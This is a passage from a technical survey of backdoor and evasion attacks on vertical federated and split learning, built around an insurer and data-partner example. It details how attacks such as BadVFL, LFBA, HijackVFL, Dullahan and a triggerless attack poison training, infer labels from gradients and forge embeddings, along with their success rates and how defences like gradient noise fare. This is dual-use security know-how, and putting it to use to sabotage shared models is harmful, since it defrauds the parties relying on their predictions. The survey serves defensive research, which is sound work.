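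$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - p)\,\tau$$

Suppose $w$ starts at 0 and both parties' features point to low risk, with $u = 2$ and $v = 2$. The model gives a probability of 0.982, so the factor $1 - p$ is only 0.018. If the firm uses a high-risk person's features instead, $v$ might be −2. The probability and the factor are then both 0.5, so the same training step increases the trigger's weight about 28 times as much.

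The substituted record is also closer to what the firm will submit when it uses the backdoor, which is the trigger combined with a high-risk applicant's data. The clinic's features don't change, so $w$ must still grow large enough to outweigh them too.

In Xuan and colleagues' tests, the substitution raised the ASR from 46.16% to 94.98% on CIFAR-10, from 44.13% to 93.15% on ImageNet, from about 63% to 98.97% on the film reviews and from about 88% to 99.11% on the tissue images. Taking the replacements from the whole dataset instead of the same batch made almost no difference. On ImageNet, the ASR fell when the attacker poisoned more than 3% of the samples. Xuan and colleagues think this is because the attacker's features became less reliable and the top model came to depend more on other features.

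### The conditions behind the 93% claim

BadVFL (Xuan) reportedly succeeds more than 93% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%. That rate is a share of the whole training set, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet, so the ImageNet experiment must have used a subset of about 10,000 images. Two parties held equal shares of the features, and the top model was a linear layer followed by a softmax. The trigger was a white square in the centre of the image or an artificial start marker in the middle of a review. Each success rate is an average over all target classes, with three different known samples per class, so it does not depend on one favourable choice.

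Xuan and colleagues found that a trigger square in the centre worked clearly better than one in a corner, because the centre contributes more to the classification and the square covers the features there. Covering them is another way to weaken the ordinary features.

Main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on three datasets and by 2.38 points on the tissue images. Adding noise to the gradients had mixed results. On CIFAR-10, noise with a variance of 0.001 reduced the ASR to 30% with little loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a variance of only 0.0001 severely weakened the attack but lowered main-task accuracy by nearly 20 points. An active party would have to find a suitable noise level for each task without knowing whether there was an attacker. Setting small gradient values to zero left the attack largely intact on every dataset except ImageNet, where it also ruined the model's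 accuracy.

### LFBA and the meaning of "label-free"

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that earlier attacks require labels or target-class samples that a passive party would not have. Their attack, LFBA, uses the gradients of the attacker's embeddings to choose which samples to poison. It works on the same principle as the cosine test above, but the attacker groups the samples without a known target-class sample to compare them with.

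Shen and colleagues also observed that models tend to ignore the trigger because they learn the original features instead. To disrupt that learning, they switch selected poison samples. The substitution in BadVFL (Xuan) has the same purpose. The small factor of 0.018 in the example above illustrates how a model can ignore the trigger.

In a "label-free" attack, the attacker starts without labelled samples but gets label information from the gradients. As with the sign rule, the attacker can separate the samples into groups but can't tell which label each group has. If the wearable firm planted a backdoor for the wrong group, the trigger would cause its favoured applicants to be refused.

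An attacker can build a backdoor towards some class from the gradients alone, but needs further knowledge to choose the class. This helps explain why Zhao and colleagues still list target-class labels among LFBA's requirements. They suggest that a realistic attacker would prepare a separate trigger for every group, then send triggered queries after deployment and observe the responses to learn which class each trigger produces. LFBA uses one fixed trigger and was not designed for this.

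Grouping by gradients also works only for a limited time. According to *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), it typically happens very early in training, when the gradients change most. The embeddings used in BadVFL (Naseri) become informative only later, once the bottom model has learned something about the task. Zhao and colleagues observed both patterns and noted that the attacker cannot control how quickly the model learns. Mistakes at this stage matter because LFBA's success in their benchmark was very sensitive to wrong labels.

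### The three attacks compared

| | BadVFL (Naseri) | BadVFL (Xuan) | LFBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | A few labelled examples that include the source and target classes | One training sample of the target class | No labelled samples, but the attacker must know which group is the target to aim at a chosen class |
| How it finds samples | Classifier trained on embeddings | Direction of gradients after replacing features | Groups of similar gradients |
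| Trigger | Small patch at the most sensitive place in each image; out-of-range values in tables | Fixed white square or inserted word | Fixed pattern in the input |
| How it strengthens the trigger | Moves target-class embeddings towards triggered source-class embeddings | Replaces the attacker's ordinary features | Switches selected poison samples |
| Poisoning rate | 1% to 50% of the target class | 1% of all training samples | No figure in the abstract |
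| Reported ASR | 74% to 85% at a 10% budget with random classes | 93.15% to 99.11% | Abstract claims effectiveness "in various settings" |

On CIFAR-10, a 10% budget in BadVFL (Naseri) and a 1% rate in BadVFL (Xuan) both amount to 500 poisoned images, but their respective ASRs of 85% and 94.98% are not directly comparable. Naseri and colleagues used a deeper top model, which tends to make BadVFL (Xuan) less effective, but their attack only had to turn one class into another. When Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks and LFBA under common settings on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 57.19% for BadVFL (Xuan), 26.33% for LFBA and 15.49% for BadVFL (Naseri).

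## 2023–2025: Colluding parties, encrypted messages and a malicious server

Most of the attacks so far involve one malicious passive party that reads its own gradients unencrypted. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers also studied colluding attackers, systems that encrypt their messages, graph data, and servers that attack their own clients.

### Attackers who pool their features

When many parties each hold a small piece of every sample, a single attacker may see too little to recognise the target class. If its piece of a photograph shows only sky, it cannot tell whether there is a truck below. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) considers networks of sensors or drones in which an adversary has taken over several devices. The compromised devices send each other their raw features and agree on which samples to poison.

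The attackers infer the labels before joint training begins, without using the server's gradients, so the server cannot prevent this by blurring them. However, the attackers need more labels at the start. They had between 350 and 560 labelled samples, depending on the dataset, whereas VILLAIN and BadVFL (Xuan) can start from one. On CIFAR-10 they had 350, or 0.7% of the training images, including about 49 from the target class.

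Each attacker joins its features to those of its neighbours in the attackers' network and trains a variational autoencoder on the result. The encoder compresses a sample into a short vector, and the decoder reconstructs the sample from that vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so the attacker can later draw a random vector from that distribution and decode it into an artificial sample.

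The labelled samples serve to separate the target class from the others. Let $\mu_a$ and $\mu_p$ be the encoder's mean vectors for two target-class samples, and $\mu_n$ the vector for a sample of another class. The attacker adds the triplet loss

$$\max\left(\lVert \mu_a - \mu_p \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_a - \mu_n \rVert^2 + \kappa,\; 0\right)$$

which is zero only when the sample of the other class is farther away by at least the margin $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the value for CIFAR-10, squared distances of 0.5 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.3, and distances of 0.1 and 0.6 give none. For each $\mu_a$, the attacker uses the farthest sample of the same class and the nearest of another, because these are the hardest to get right.

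A small classifier then uses the remaining samples' vectors to label them, and the attacker keeps those that the classifier assigns to the target class with very high confidence. Finally, the attackers vote. One of them collects all the lists and keeps a sample if it appears on more than $\lceil A/2 \rceil$ of them, where $A$ is the number of attackers. With five attackers, a sample needs four votes.

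Fu and colleagues had found that a bottom model without joint training was almost useless for inferring CIFAR-10 labels from 40 examples. Lee and colleagues' attackers had almost nine times as many labels. Their label inference was still not very accurate on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor worked. Lee and colleagues conclude that some inference errors do no harm if true target-class samples clearly outnumber the misidentified ones.

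### Dividing the trigger

For each chosen sample, the attackers replace their features with artificial ones from the decoder, then add the trigger. Like the substitution in BadVFL (Xuan), the replacement makes the top model rely less on ordinary features.

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the trigger among the attackers. In the first, one pattern has a fixed position in the whole image, and each attacker adds only the part that falls within its own features, which may be nothing. In the second, each attacker adds its own small pattern at a random position. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 97.65% with the shared pattern and 94.95% with separate ones. Without the artificial features, it fell to 12.13% and 0.33%, respectively. The shared pattern gave steadier results because the top model always received it in the same place, but it requires closer coordination.

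Voting also raised the average ASR on CIFAR-10, from 34.45% when each attacker used its own list with separate patterns to 98.79%. Without an agreed list, many samples carried only part of the trigger, and some attackers' genuine features remained in place.

The main experiments had ten clients, five of them attackers, and usually a poisoning rate of 1%. Lee and colleagues measured the ASR on random test samples from outside the target class. The table shows the ASR without a defence and with noise added to the server's gradients.

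| Dataset | Cooperative attack | BadVFL (Xuan) | VILLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.89% / 86.88% | 36.53% / 25.88% | 53.29% / 0.66% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.23% / 81.47% | 63.40% / 38.64% | 41.57% / 1.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.95% / 89.50% | 36.45% / 9.38% | 67.10% / 2.26% |

The comparison favours the new attack because the other two were designed for a single attacker, and Lee and colleagues had to add the voting and trigger splitting themselves. But the effect of noise fits how the attacks work, since only the older two infer labels from gradients. Lee and colleagues say the server can add this noise without much harm to the main task. That is true for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 noise with a variance of only 10⁻¹⁰ reduced main-task accuracy under the cooperative attack from 58.24% to 47.84%, a surprisingly large loss.

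### The network between the attackers

Distance or poor radio links may prevent some attackers from communicating directly. If five of ten clients are attackers connected in a line, the three in the middle each see three tenths of every sample, and the two at the ends each see two tenths. If all five can communicate with one another, each sees half.

Lee and colleagues measure this by algebraic connectivity, written $\rho$. This is the second smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with each attacker's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two attackers are linked. It is about 0.1 for ten attackers in a line and 10 when all ten are linked to each other.

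Their convergence analysis asks how far the attack can keep training from settling. Let $J(\theta)$ be the loss over all training samples, $K$ the number of participants including the server, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate at step $t$. The constant $s$ limits how quickly the gradient of $J$ can change, $\Gamma$ limits the random variation between batches, and $\delta(\rho)$ limits the average squared change that the attackers cause in any participant's gradient. Then, for small enough learning rates,

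$$\min_{t<T} \mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{4J(\theta_0)}{\sum_t \eta_t} + \frac{4\sum_t \eta_t^2}{\sum_t \eta_t}\,K s\,(\Gamma + \delta(\rho)) + 2K\delta(\rho)$$

If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the first two terms approach zero as training continues. The last term remains, but it is zero when there is no attack, so the gradient must then come close to zero at some point. The formula no longer guarantees this under an attack.

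This is an upper limit on the damage, so it does not prove that the attack harms the model or that the backdoor works. In the experiments, main-task accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. Lee and colleagues also assume that $\delta$ grows with $\rho$, because attackers who see more features will identify more samples to poison.

They checked this assumption with twenty clients, ten of them attackers. The disturbance to the top model's gradients grew with connectivity but levelled off at a $\rho$ of about 1, so a sparse network was nearly as disruptive as a complete one. With the attackers in a line, the vote selected no samples on MNIST or SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), so there was no attack. In a separate test, the ASR also tended to rise with connectivity.

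The attack success rate also generally rose with the number of attackers, even though the total trigger area stayed the same. But additional attackers also control more of the top model's input, so this result does not show how much of the increase came from cooperation.

Collusion also undermines the insurer's main advantage, which is that it can compare one party's embedding with another's. If the wearable firm and the clinic plan the attack together, they can make their embeddings consistent with each other. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 benchmark includes tests with two attackers.

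### Encryption hides a false value as well as a true one

Some VFL systems encrypt the embeddings, the gradients or both. In an additively homomorphic scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

$$\text{Enc}(a) \cdot \text{Enc}(b) = \text{Enc}(a + b)$$

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a value, but it does not show that the sender computed the value honestly. Suppose the wearable firm's bottom model produces 2.1, but its trigger adds 0.4 and the firm encrypts 2.5. The result is a valid encrypted number, so the scheme adds it to the clinic's number as usual, and the sum includes the extra 0.4. *Backdoor Attack on Encryption-Protected Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen et al., 2025) presents an attack for this setting, called BAEVFL.

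Encryption can make an attack harder to prepare by hiding the gradients for individual people. But Liu and colleagues recovered labels from decrypted batch averages in 2021, and gradient replacement worked on encrypted messages. The cooperative attack infers labels before the first message is sent, so encrypting the gradients would not affect that step.

Encryption can also make defence harder. An insurer that sees only encrypted embeddings cannot easily check them for extreme or repeated values, or compare the clinic's embeddings with the wearable firm's. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, could partly help by letting the firm show that it ran an agreed bottom model on some input without revealing the input. That would stop the firm from writing a trigger into the embedding, but not from running the agreed model on falsified activity records.

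### What neighbours add in graph data

In the attacks described so far, each person's embedding depends only on that person's record. A graph neural network also uses the records of people or objects connected to that person. *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a credit model built by a lender, a social media platform and an online shop. The lender knows the transactions and credit labels, the platform knows who is connected to whom, and the shop knows what people buy. Each person is a node and each connection an edge.

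All parties know the full list of nodes, so an attacker cannot invent new ones to carry a trigger, as some attacks on ordinary graph networks do. The attack, called BVG, instead changes the attributes of existing nodes. It adds one pattern to the node it wants to misclassify, another to the node's direct neighbours, another to their neighbours, and so on:

$$\delta = (\delta^0, \delta^1, \dots, \delta^M)$$

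Suppose one layer of the network averages the attributes of a node and its four neighbours. Adding 0.1 to one attribute of the node alone raises the average by 0.02, but adding 0.1 to that attribute in all five nodes raises it by 0.1. The attacker can therefore have a larger effect while keeping each change small. It computes the embeddings itself, so it can alter the neighbours' attributes for this one calculation and use the true values everywhere else.

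The attacker adjusts the trigger during training, using the gradients for a few nodes that it knows belong to the target class:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta - \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell)\right)$$

The sign function moves every value by the same step $\alpha$, in whichever direction lowers the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the trigger within a size limit $\epsilon$. The attacker uses the active party's honest gradients for these nodes to improve the trigger, so it does not need to forge anything.

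With so few poisoned nodes, a backdoor that works after one pass through the data may fail after the next. The attacker cannot see the model's predictions, so it estimates success from the average cosine similarity between its embeddings of the triggered nodes. If the similarity is below a threshold, it restores its bottom model and trigger from the previous pass. This estimate is rough because nodes of the same class may have similar embeddings anyway. The average also includes each node's similarity to itself, which adds 0.25 to the result when there are four nodes.

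Yang and colleagues report an ASR of over 99% with four known target-class nodes, and little effect on the main task. They tested three kinds of graph neural network on Cora, Cora_ml and Pubmed, which are citation networks of scientific papers, and divided the node features equally among the parties. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a lender's data.

### When the party with the labels attacks

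Yang and colleagues leave the active party out of their threat model because it can easily plant a backdoor by changing labels. To make a pattern in its own features the trigger, the insurer only has to compute the loss for people with this pattern as if they belonged to the target class. The passive parties then train their bottom models on the resulting gradients, which they can't check because they have no labels.

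The insurer rarely has a reason to plant a backdoor, since it controls the predictions and can change one directly. A backdoor becomes useful if someone else runs or inspects the model, or if a dishonest employee wants to influence later decisions without having access to them.

It is harder for the active party to plant a trigger in another party's features. The insurer cannot add a pattern to the wearable firm's records, and it usually does not know which ones already contain a trigger. The closest experiments are in horizontal split learning, where a server tries to plant a trigger in data that only its clients hold.

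### A server that could not teach its clients the trigger

In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) divided samples, not features, among one to seven clients. Each client had complete images and ran the first layers of the network, while the server had the labels and ran the remaining layers. The server was the attacker and had its own images from the same distribution.

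In the first attack, the server creates a surrogate client, an imitation that runs on its own computers with images that contain the trigger. It then trains on a mixture of the honest client's loss and the surrogate's loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{honest}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{surrogate}}$$

This attack's ASR reached 100% on MNIST in the best case. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was low in most settings, though it reached 78.6% and 78.7% respectively with one of the networks. The attack did worse when clients ran more layers. In these tests, it used an 8-by-8-pixel trigger and poisoned half of the surrogate's images. In early tests with a 4-by-4-pixel trigger, the ASR did not exceed 30% even on MNIST.

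Tajalli and colleagues explain the failures by the way a client's weights change. Take a weight $w$ that multiplies an input $a$ in the client's network. With $z$ for the neuron's total input, $\sigma$ for its activation function and $g$ for the gradient that arrives from the layers above, the correction depends on

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = g\,\sigma'(z)\,a$$

The server influences $g$, but $a$ comes from the client's own data. If $w$ belongs to a pixel that is black in every training image, $a$ is 0 and the weight never changes, whatever the server sends. The client's layers therefore cannot learn a trigger that the client's images do not contain.

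A further weakness is that the surrogate's loss does not depend on the honest client's embedding, so the gradient for that embedding is only $\alpha$ times the honest one. The surrogate can affect the client only by changing the server's layers. MNIST images are so simple that the client's first layers probably pass the trigger on without having learned it, and the poisoned server layers then detect it.

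The second attack inserts an autoencoder between the client and the server. The autoencoder is meant to turn half of the incoming embeddings into embeddings of images with the trigger, and the server sends the resulting gradients back to the client. The attack success rate was close to zero in most tests.

### Dullahan: changing the server's layers after training

*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) had more success with a server that has no labels. Its system is U-shaped, so the server runs only the middle layers. A single client holds all the images and labels, so the features are again not partitioned.

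The server trains honestly and records the embeddings it receives. It also has a separate set of labelled images of the same kind, about a tenth as many as the client. After training, it carries out the attack in four steps:

1. It trains a surrogate of the client's first layers. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the surrogate's embeddings from the recorded ones, and the surrogate learns to fool it.
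2. It runs its images through the surrogate with and without the trigger. It finds the 50 positions in the embedding that change most and notes their average values with the trigger.
3. It sorts the outputs of its own layers into as many clusters as there are classes. Its target-class images show which cluster belongs to the target, and it uses the centre of that cluster, $t_e$, in place of a label.
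4. It retrains its layers $f_s$ so that embeddings with the trigger values produce $t_e$, while the recorded embeddings still produce their earlier outputs.

Across three networks and three datasets, the ASR ranged from 75.40% to 100%, and main-task accuracy fell by at most 1.18 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 75.40% and 81.40%. The surrogate did not have to be very accurate. When it replaced the client's first layers in one of the CIFAR-10 models, the model's accuracy fell from 81.30% to 55.48%.

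The two studies did not test their attacks under the same conditions, but the designs suggest why one did better.

| | Tajalli and colleagues | Dullahan |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | Samples, among one to seven clients | None; one client holds all samples |
| Labels for the client's data | Server has them | Client keeps them |
| Server's own images | As many as each client | About a tenth of the client's |
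| What the server manipulates | Its own layers and the gradients, during training | Its own layers, after training |
| Surrogate client | Not matched to the real client's embeddings | Trained to match the real client's embeddings |

Dullahan's advantage is that it estimates how the client's layers already respond to the trigger and adapts the server's layers to that response, so the client's layers do not need to learn anything new. Access to labels does not explain the difference, since the less successful server had them. Pu and colleagues also describe a 2023 attack by Yu and colleagues in which a server with labels succeeded by manipulating gradients, but they argue that a client could detect this attack by looking for abnormal gradients.

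Dullahan leaves no such evidence during training. A client might still detect it by sending the server the same embeddings before and after the alteration, because retraining is unlikely to reproduce every output exactly. Adding noise to the training images did not stop the attack.

Some of this carries over to VFL. The formula for $\partial L/\partial w$ also applies to a passive party's bottom model, so an insurer would find it hard to make the wearable firm's model learn a pattern that never occurs in that firm's records. Dullahan's method could in principle work on an insurer's top model, but the insurer would need records similar to the wearable firm's and could change the predictions without this method.

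### SafeSplit and malicious clients

Shabbir and colleagues point out that split learning lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of training, especially with several clients. SafeSplit, which Rieger and colleagues presented in 2025, is a server-side defence against malicious clients. It is for horizontal, U-shaped split learning, in which clients keep their own labels and take turns training with the server. A malicious client can therefore attach the target label to images with a trigger.

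The server cannot see the images or labels, but it can see how each client's turn changes the server's own layers. SafeSplit converts these parameter changes into frequencies and measures how far the parameters have rotated from their earlier direction. If a client's turn looks malicious, the server goes back to an earlier version of the model that passed the checks.

SafeSplit does not transfer directly to VFL because it depends on each client training separately, so that the server can attribute a change to one client and undo it. In VFL, every party contributes to every training step. The insurer therefore has no separate turn by the wearable firm to examine, and no earlier version of the model without the firm's influence.

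## 2023–2026: Changing predictions at inference without poisoning the training

Most of the attacks described so far tamper with training so that the finished model responds to a trigger. But the insurer needs a new embedding from the wearable firm for every applicant, so the firm could train honestly and then send a false embedding for one of them. How well this works depends on how much the model relies on the firm's data.

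### Inputs that outweigh the other parties

In *ADI*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022; presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023) looked for "adversarial dominating inputs", which are inputs from one party that fix the joint prediction almost regardless of what the others send. In their example, a financial technology company and a bank jointly predict credit scores. A dominating input from the company makes the model predict a high score, however poor the customer's records at the bank are.

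Let $x_a^*$ be the attacker's input, $x_b$ the other party's input, and $f$ the model's score for the label the attacker wants. The input is dominating if the score hardly varies across the other party's data $D_b$:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x_b \in D_b}\left[f(x_a^*, x_b)\right] \leq \epsilon$$

Pang and colleagues prove that such inputs exist in split neural networks and in vertical logistic regression, so this attack, unlike most in the field, also applies to regressions. A logistic regression adds up the parties' evidence and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the bank's evidence ranges from −3 to 3. If the company's evidence is 0, the probability ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. If it is 8, the probability stays above 0.99 whatever the bank's data are.

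The attacker may also have a financial motive. Some VFL systems pay partners according to how much their data contribute to each prediction, so a party that dominates the prediction collects most of the reward.

To construct a dominating input, the attacker changes its own features to lower both the loss for the label it wants and the saliency of the other party's data, which measures how strongly the output responds to them. This requires a few of the other party's records (20 on MNIST). Pang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could get these by conspiring with some customers, who tell it what data they give the bank. The attacker then estimates the gradients from the joint predictions for slightly different records, so it has to see those predictions, which the insurer in the running example does not share.

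In the experiments, an input counted as dominating if the model predicted the attacker's label for at least 95% of the other party's test inputs. The table shows the share of the attacker's inputs that were dominating before and after the attack. The "small changes" stay within each feature's normal variance.

| Dataset | Before the attack | Small changes | Unlimited changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 0.00% | 40.0% | 45.2% |
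| Credit | 25.0% | 54.1% | 99.0% |
| Vehicle | 0.86% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | 0.87% | 33.9% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.63% | 91.3% | 97.7% |

In the Credit row, the attack with small changes gained almost nothing over random values from the normal range of the attacker's features, which dominated 52.7% of the time. On the other datasets, random values rarely or never dominated. An attacker who had none of the other party's records, only the range of its features, still succeeded with 15.5% of its inputs on MNIST and 69.3% on CIFAR-10.

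Pang and colleagues also built a testing tool for developers. It mutates inputs at random, keeps the mutations that reduce the other party's saliency, and repeats the process. All parties must share their saliency scores. In separate runs totalling 92 hours, the tool found 1,689 inputs that dominated at the 95% level and 631 at the 99% level. The same input could appear in both runs, so the total of 2,320 may include duplicates.

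### HijackVFL: replaying or generating an embedding

A dominating input has to overcome nearly everything the other party might send. In *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aim only to make the model assign people from one chosen class to another. Their method, later called HijackVFL, has two forms.

The replay attack reuses a genuine embedding. The attacker looks for a person whom the model assigns to the target class with high confidence, stores the embedding it sent for that person, and sends it again for someone else. The generation attack builds a stronger vector from scratch. Let $F_j(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to class $j$ when the attacker sends $v$. The attacker tries to lower the gap between the target class and its strongest rival,

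$$\ell(v) = \max_{j \neq t} F_j(v) - F_t(v)$$

which is negative once the target class wins. The attacker starts with a vector of zeros and tests one entry at a time. If raising the entry by 0.01 gives a gap of 0.398 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.402, the estimated slope is (0.398 − 0.402) / 0.02 = −0.2, so the attacker raises the entry. The experiments allowed 300 such steps, or 600 queries. Because a bank may let each person apply only once in a given period, the attacker prepares the vector in advance on other people from the source class.

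Both forms need the model's class probabilities. Qiu and colleagues argue that a partner may receive these for its own decisions or to work out its payment, but Zhao and colleagues consider such access incompatible with VFL. For an attacker who can't see the probabilities, Qiu and colleagues propose a surrogate, an imitation of the top model that uses only the attacker's embeddings. The attacker trains it on labelled samples from every class, totalling 1% of the training set (500 images for CIFAR-10). To augment these samples, the attacker mixes pairs of them, and their labels in the same proportion. It then adjusts a target-class embedding until the surrogate is highly confident. Because the surrogate does not use the honest parties' features, the attacker cannot check whether the adjusted embedding will outweigh them.

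This variant also poisons the training. The attacker adds a fixed vector of random noise to the embeddings of its labelled target-class samples, so that the top model relies more on the attacker's contribution. Of the three main variants, only the one where the attacker sees the model's outputs and has no labels avoids poisoning the training.

### How much depends on the attacker's share

Qiu and colleagues ran their tests with two parties and varied the attacker's share of the features from 10% to 90%. Without poisoning, the generation attack succeeded almost 99% of the time on three two-class tasks (company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews) once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker needed more than half of the features. On photographs of facial expressions, the attack reached 99% only with a 90% share.

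Poisoning helped most when the attacker was weak. With an attacker holding half of each CIFAR-10 image, it raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%, and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%. On the bankruptcy data, the poisoned version succeeded over 99% of the time with only a tenth of the features, though the abstract reports nearly 90% for a two-class task with that share. The noise vector alone rarely changed a prediction.

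The number of features an attacker holds is only a rough guide to influence. In a test on Android apps, an attacker who held the table of permissions succeeded every time, even by replaying an embedding. An attacker who held the written descriptions succeeded every time with the generation attack but only 22.05% of the time with replay. Success also depends on the choice of classes. When the attacker held 30% of each CIFAR-10 image, the generation attack changed predictions from horse to deer 87.23% of the time and from horse to car 0.01% of the time.

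When the attacker's share of the features stayed at 10%, the attack became more successful as more parties divided the rest, probably because no single honest party then dominated the prediction. VILLAIN became weaker with more parties in its own tests, but there the attacker's share shrank as well.

In Zhao and colleagues' retest, HijackVFL's attack success rate was 64.12% on CIFAR-10 but 7.82% on KUHAR. KUHAR has eighteen classes, so a vector with no effect would score about 5.6%.

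### The triggerless attack

In February 2026, Liu, Lou and colleagues described an attack that combines honest training with no access to the model's outputs. The attacker follows the protocol during training and only keeps records. It needs at least one labelled sample per class, and it proceeds as follows:

1. It records the embeddings that its bottom model produces in the last pass through the training data, when they reflect the classes best.
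2. It computes the embeddings of its labelled samples and uses them as starting points for a clustering algorithm, which assigns a class to every recorded embedding.
3. It finds the centre $c_t$ of the embeddings assigned to the target class and multiplies it by an amplification factor $\eta$.
4. It adds different random noise $\delta$ each time, so that the insurer does not receive the same vector for different people.
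5. When the insurer requests an embedding for an applicant whose prediction the attacker wants to change, it sends

$$\tilde{h} = \eta\, c_t + \delta$$

The attacker can do this for anyone, or only for people whose genuine embedding lies closest to the centre of a chosen source class. Liu, Lou and colleagues call these options "dirty-label" and "clean-label", although neither changes any labels.

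As in the He attack, scaling helps the vector outweigh the honest parties, so the factor $\eta$ needed depends on the number of honest parties. If three honest parties each contribute −1 to a sum and the target centre contributes +1, a factor of 3 brings the total to 0 and a factor of 4 brings it to +1. This fits the experiments, where success mostly levelled off once $\eta$ exceeded the ratio of honest parties to attackers, which is 3 in this example. Success usually fell sharply when $\eta$ was more than twice that ratio.

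The main tests used one known sample per class and four passive parties (three for the Criteo advertising data). The table gives the share of manipulated samples that the model assigned to the target class.

| Dataset | Triggerless | VILLAIN | BadVFL (Naseri) | He attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.97% | 1.89% | 2.05% | 1.97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.06% | 11.57% | 7.00% | 7.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08% | 7.85% | 9.19% | 9.14% |
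| CINIC-10 | 88.54% | 0.00% | 1.20% | 4.88% |
| Criteo | 100.00% | 99.96% | 99.92% | 99.90% |

Liu, Lou and colleagues say that their attack outperforms the baselines by 2 to 50 times, but the table supports this only loosely. On Criteo there is practically no difference, and on the other datasets the ratio ranges from about 7 to more than 70.

The baselines' scores are also suspiciously low. VILLAIN almost always succeeded with four parties in its original tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One likely reason is poor label inference. Each of the four attacks correctly identified the labels of only about 21% of the CIFAR-10 samples, whereas VILLAIN's own procedure had been right for 96% of the samples it picked. The near-identical rates suggest that the attacks shared one inference method, in which case the baselines put their triggers mostly on the wrong samples. The He attack's result is even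 harder to explain. Like the triggerless attack, it sends a scaled-up centre of the target class, but it also trains the top model to recognise it, so it should do at least as well if both use the same scaling. Liu, Lou and colleagues suggest that the older attacks have to keep their changes small to avoid detection during training.

The triggerless attack's cluster centre can still work when label inference puts four in five samples in the wrong cluster. Liu, Lou and colleagues attribute this to the natural link between embeddings and labels. Averaging may cancel much of the noise, and amplification may then enlarge whatever remains. For example, if a centre gives three classes evidence of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, multiplying by 10 widens the first class's lead over the second from 0.1 to 1.

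On CINIC-10, the attack's success rate fell from 100% with one passive party to 91.87% with four, 75.14% with 16 and 54.25% with 32. The last figure is still far above chance, but the paper's claim that the attack "maintains high performance" with 32 parties is generous. With that many parties, the paper's own rule would also require the attacker to multiply the centre by slightly more than 31. The 100% result with one party means little, because the active party had no features in these tests and so the attacker supplied everything the top model received.

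### Is a trigger unnecessary?

A passive party can change predictions without planting a backdoor, as both Pang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues showed in 2022. Qiu and colleagues replayed genuine embeddings to a model that every party had trained honestly. One of their baselines, the "scale attack", multiplied a random target-class embedding by a factor such as 10, which is close to the triggerless attack without the clustering and noise. Liu, Lou and colleagues nevertheless claim to be the first to observe that triggers are not essential, and do not cite HijackVFL.

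Poisoning can still strengthen an attack. The best evidence is Qiu and colleagues' comparison of the same attacks with and without poisoning, in which it made a large difference when the attacker held few features. A planted trigger can also be smaller than the change the triggerless attack makes. VILLAIN shifts some of the numbers in the attacker's vector by a fraction of their usual spread, whereas the triggerless attack sends a vector several times as long as the typical one.

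Training honestly also limits the attacker, because the attack depends on what the attacker's bottom model has learned and how much the top model uses it. When the attacker's learning rate was a hundredth of the other parties', success on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.08% to 2.51%. Adding one layer to the attacker's bottom model alone raised success to 99.66%, the highest for the triggerless attack, but Liu, Lou and colleagues class this as malicious behaviour in training.

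### Backdoor or evasion

Liu, Lou and colleagues call their method a backdoor attack because it has the same aim and effect as one that poisons training. The model predicts correctly on ordinary embeddings and gives the attacker's chosen output on malicious ones. An insurer that accepts a high-risk applicant loses the same amount of money whether or not the training was poisoned. Zhao and colleagues also use the term broadly. They define a backdoor as an association that the attacker implants during training, but they list every variant of HijackVFL as a backdoor attack, including the one with honest training.

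The objection to calling these attacks backdoors is that the model contains only what honest participants would have put there. If a model has a backdoor whenever one party's data can change its prediction, then every useful VFL model has one. Manipulating the input of a finished model is usually called evasion, and Pang and colleagues describe dominating inputs as a generalisation of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. The word "hijacking" does not distinguish these attacks from backdoors, because *HASSLE* (2025) uses it for an attack that implants a trigger.

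If a backdoor is behaviour planted during training, the triggerless attack and the unpoisoned form of HijackVFL are evasion attacks, and the poisoned forms of HijackVFL are hybrids. To separate the effects of poisoning and evasion, researchers can send the same false embedding to a model trained without the poisoning. Any success there comes from the model's ordinary reliance on the attacker's embeddings.

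### What is left for defences to inspect

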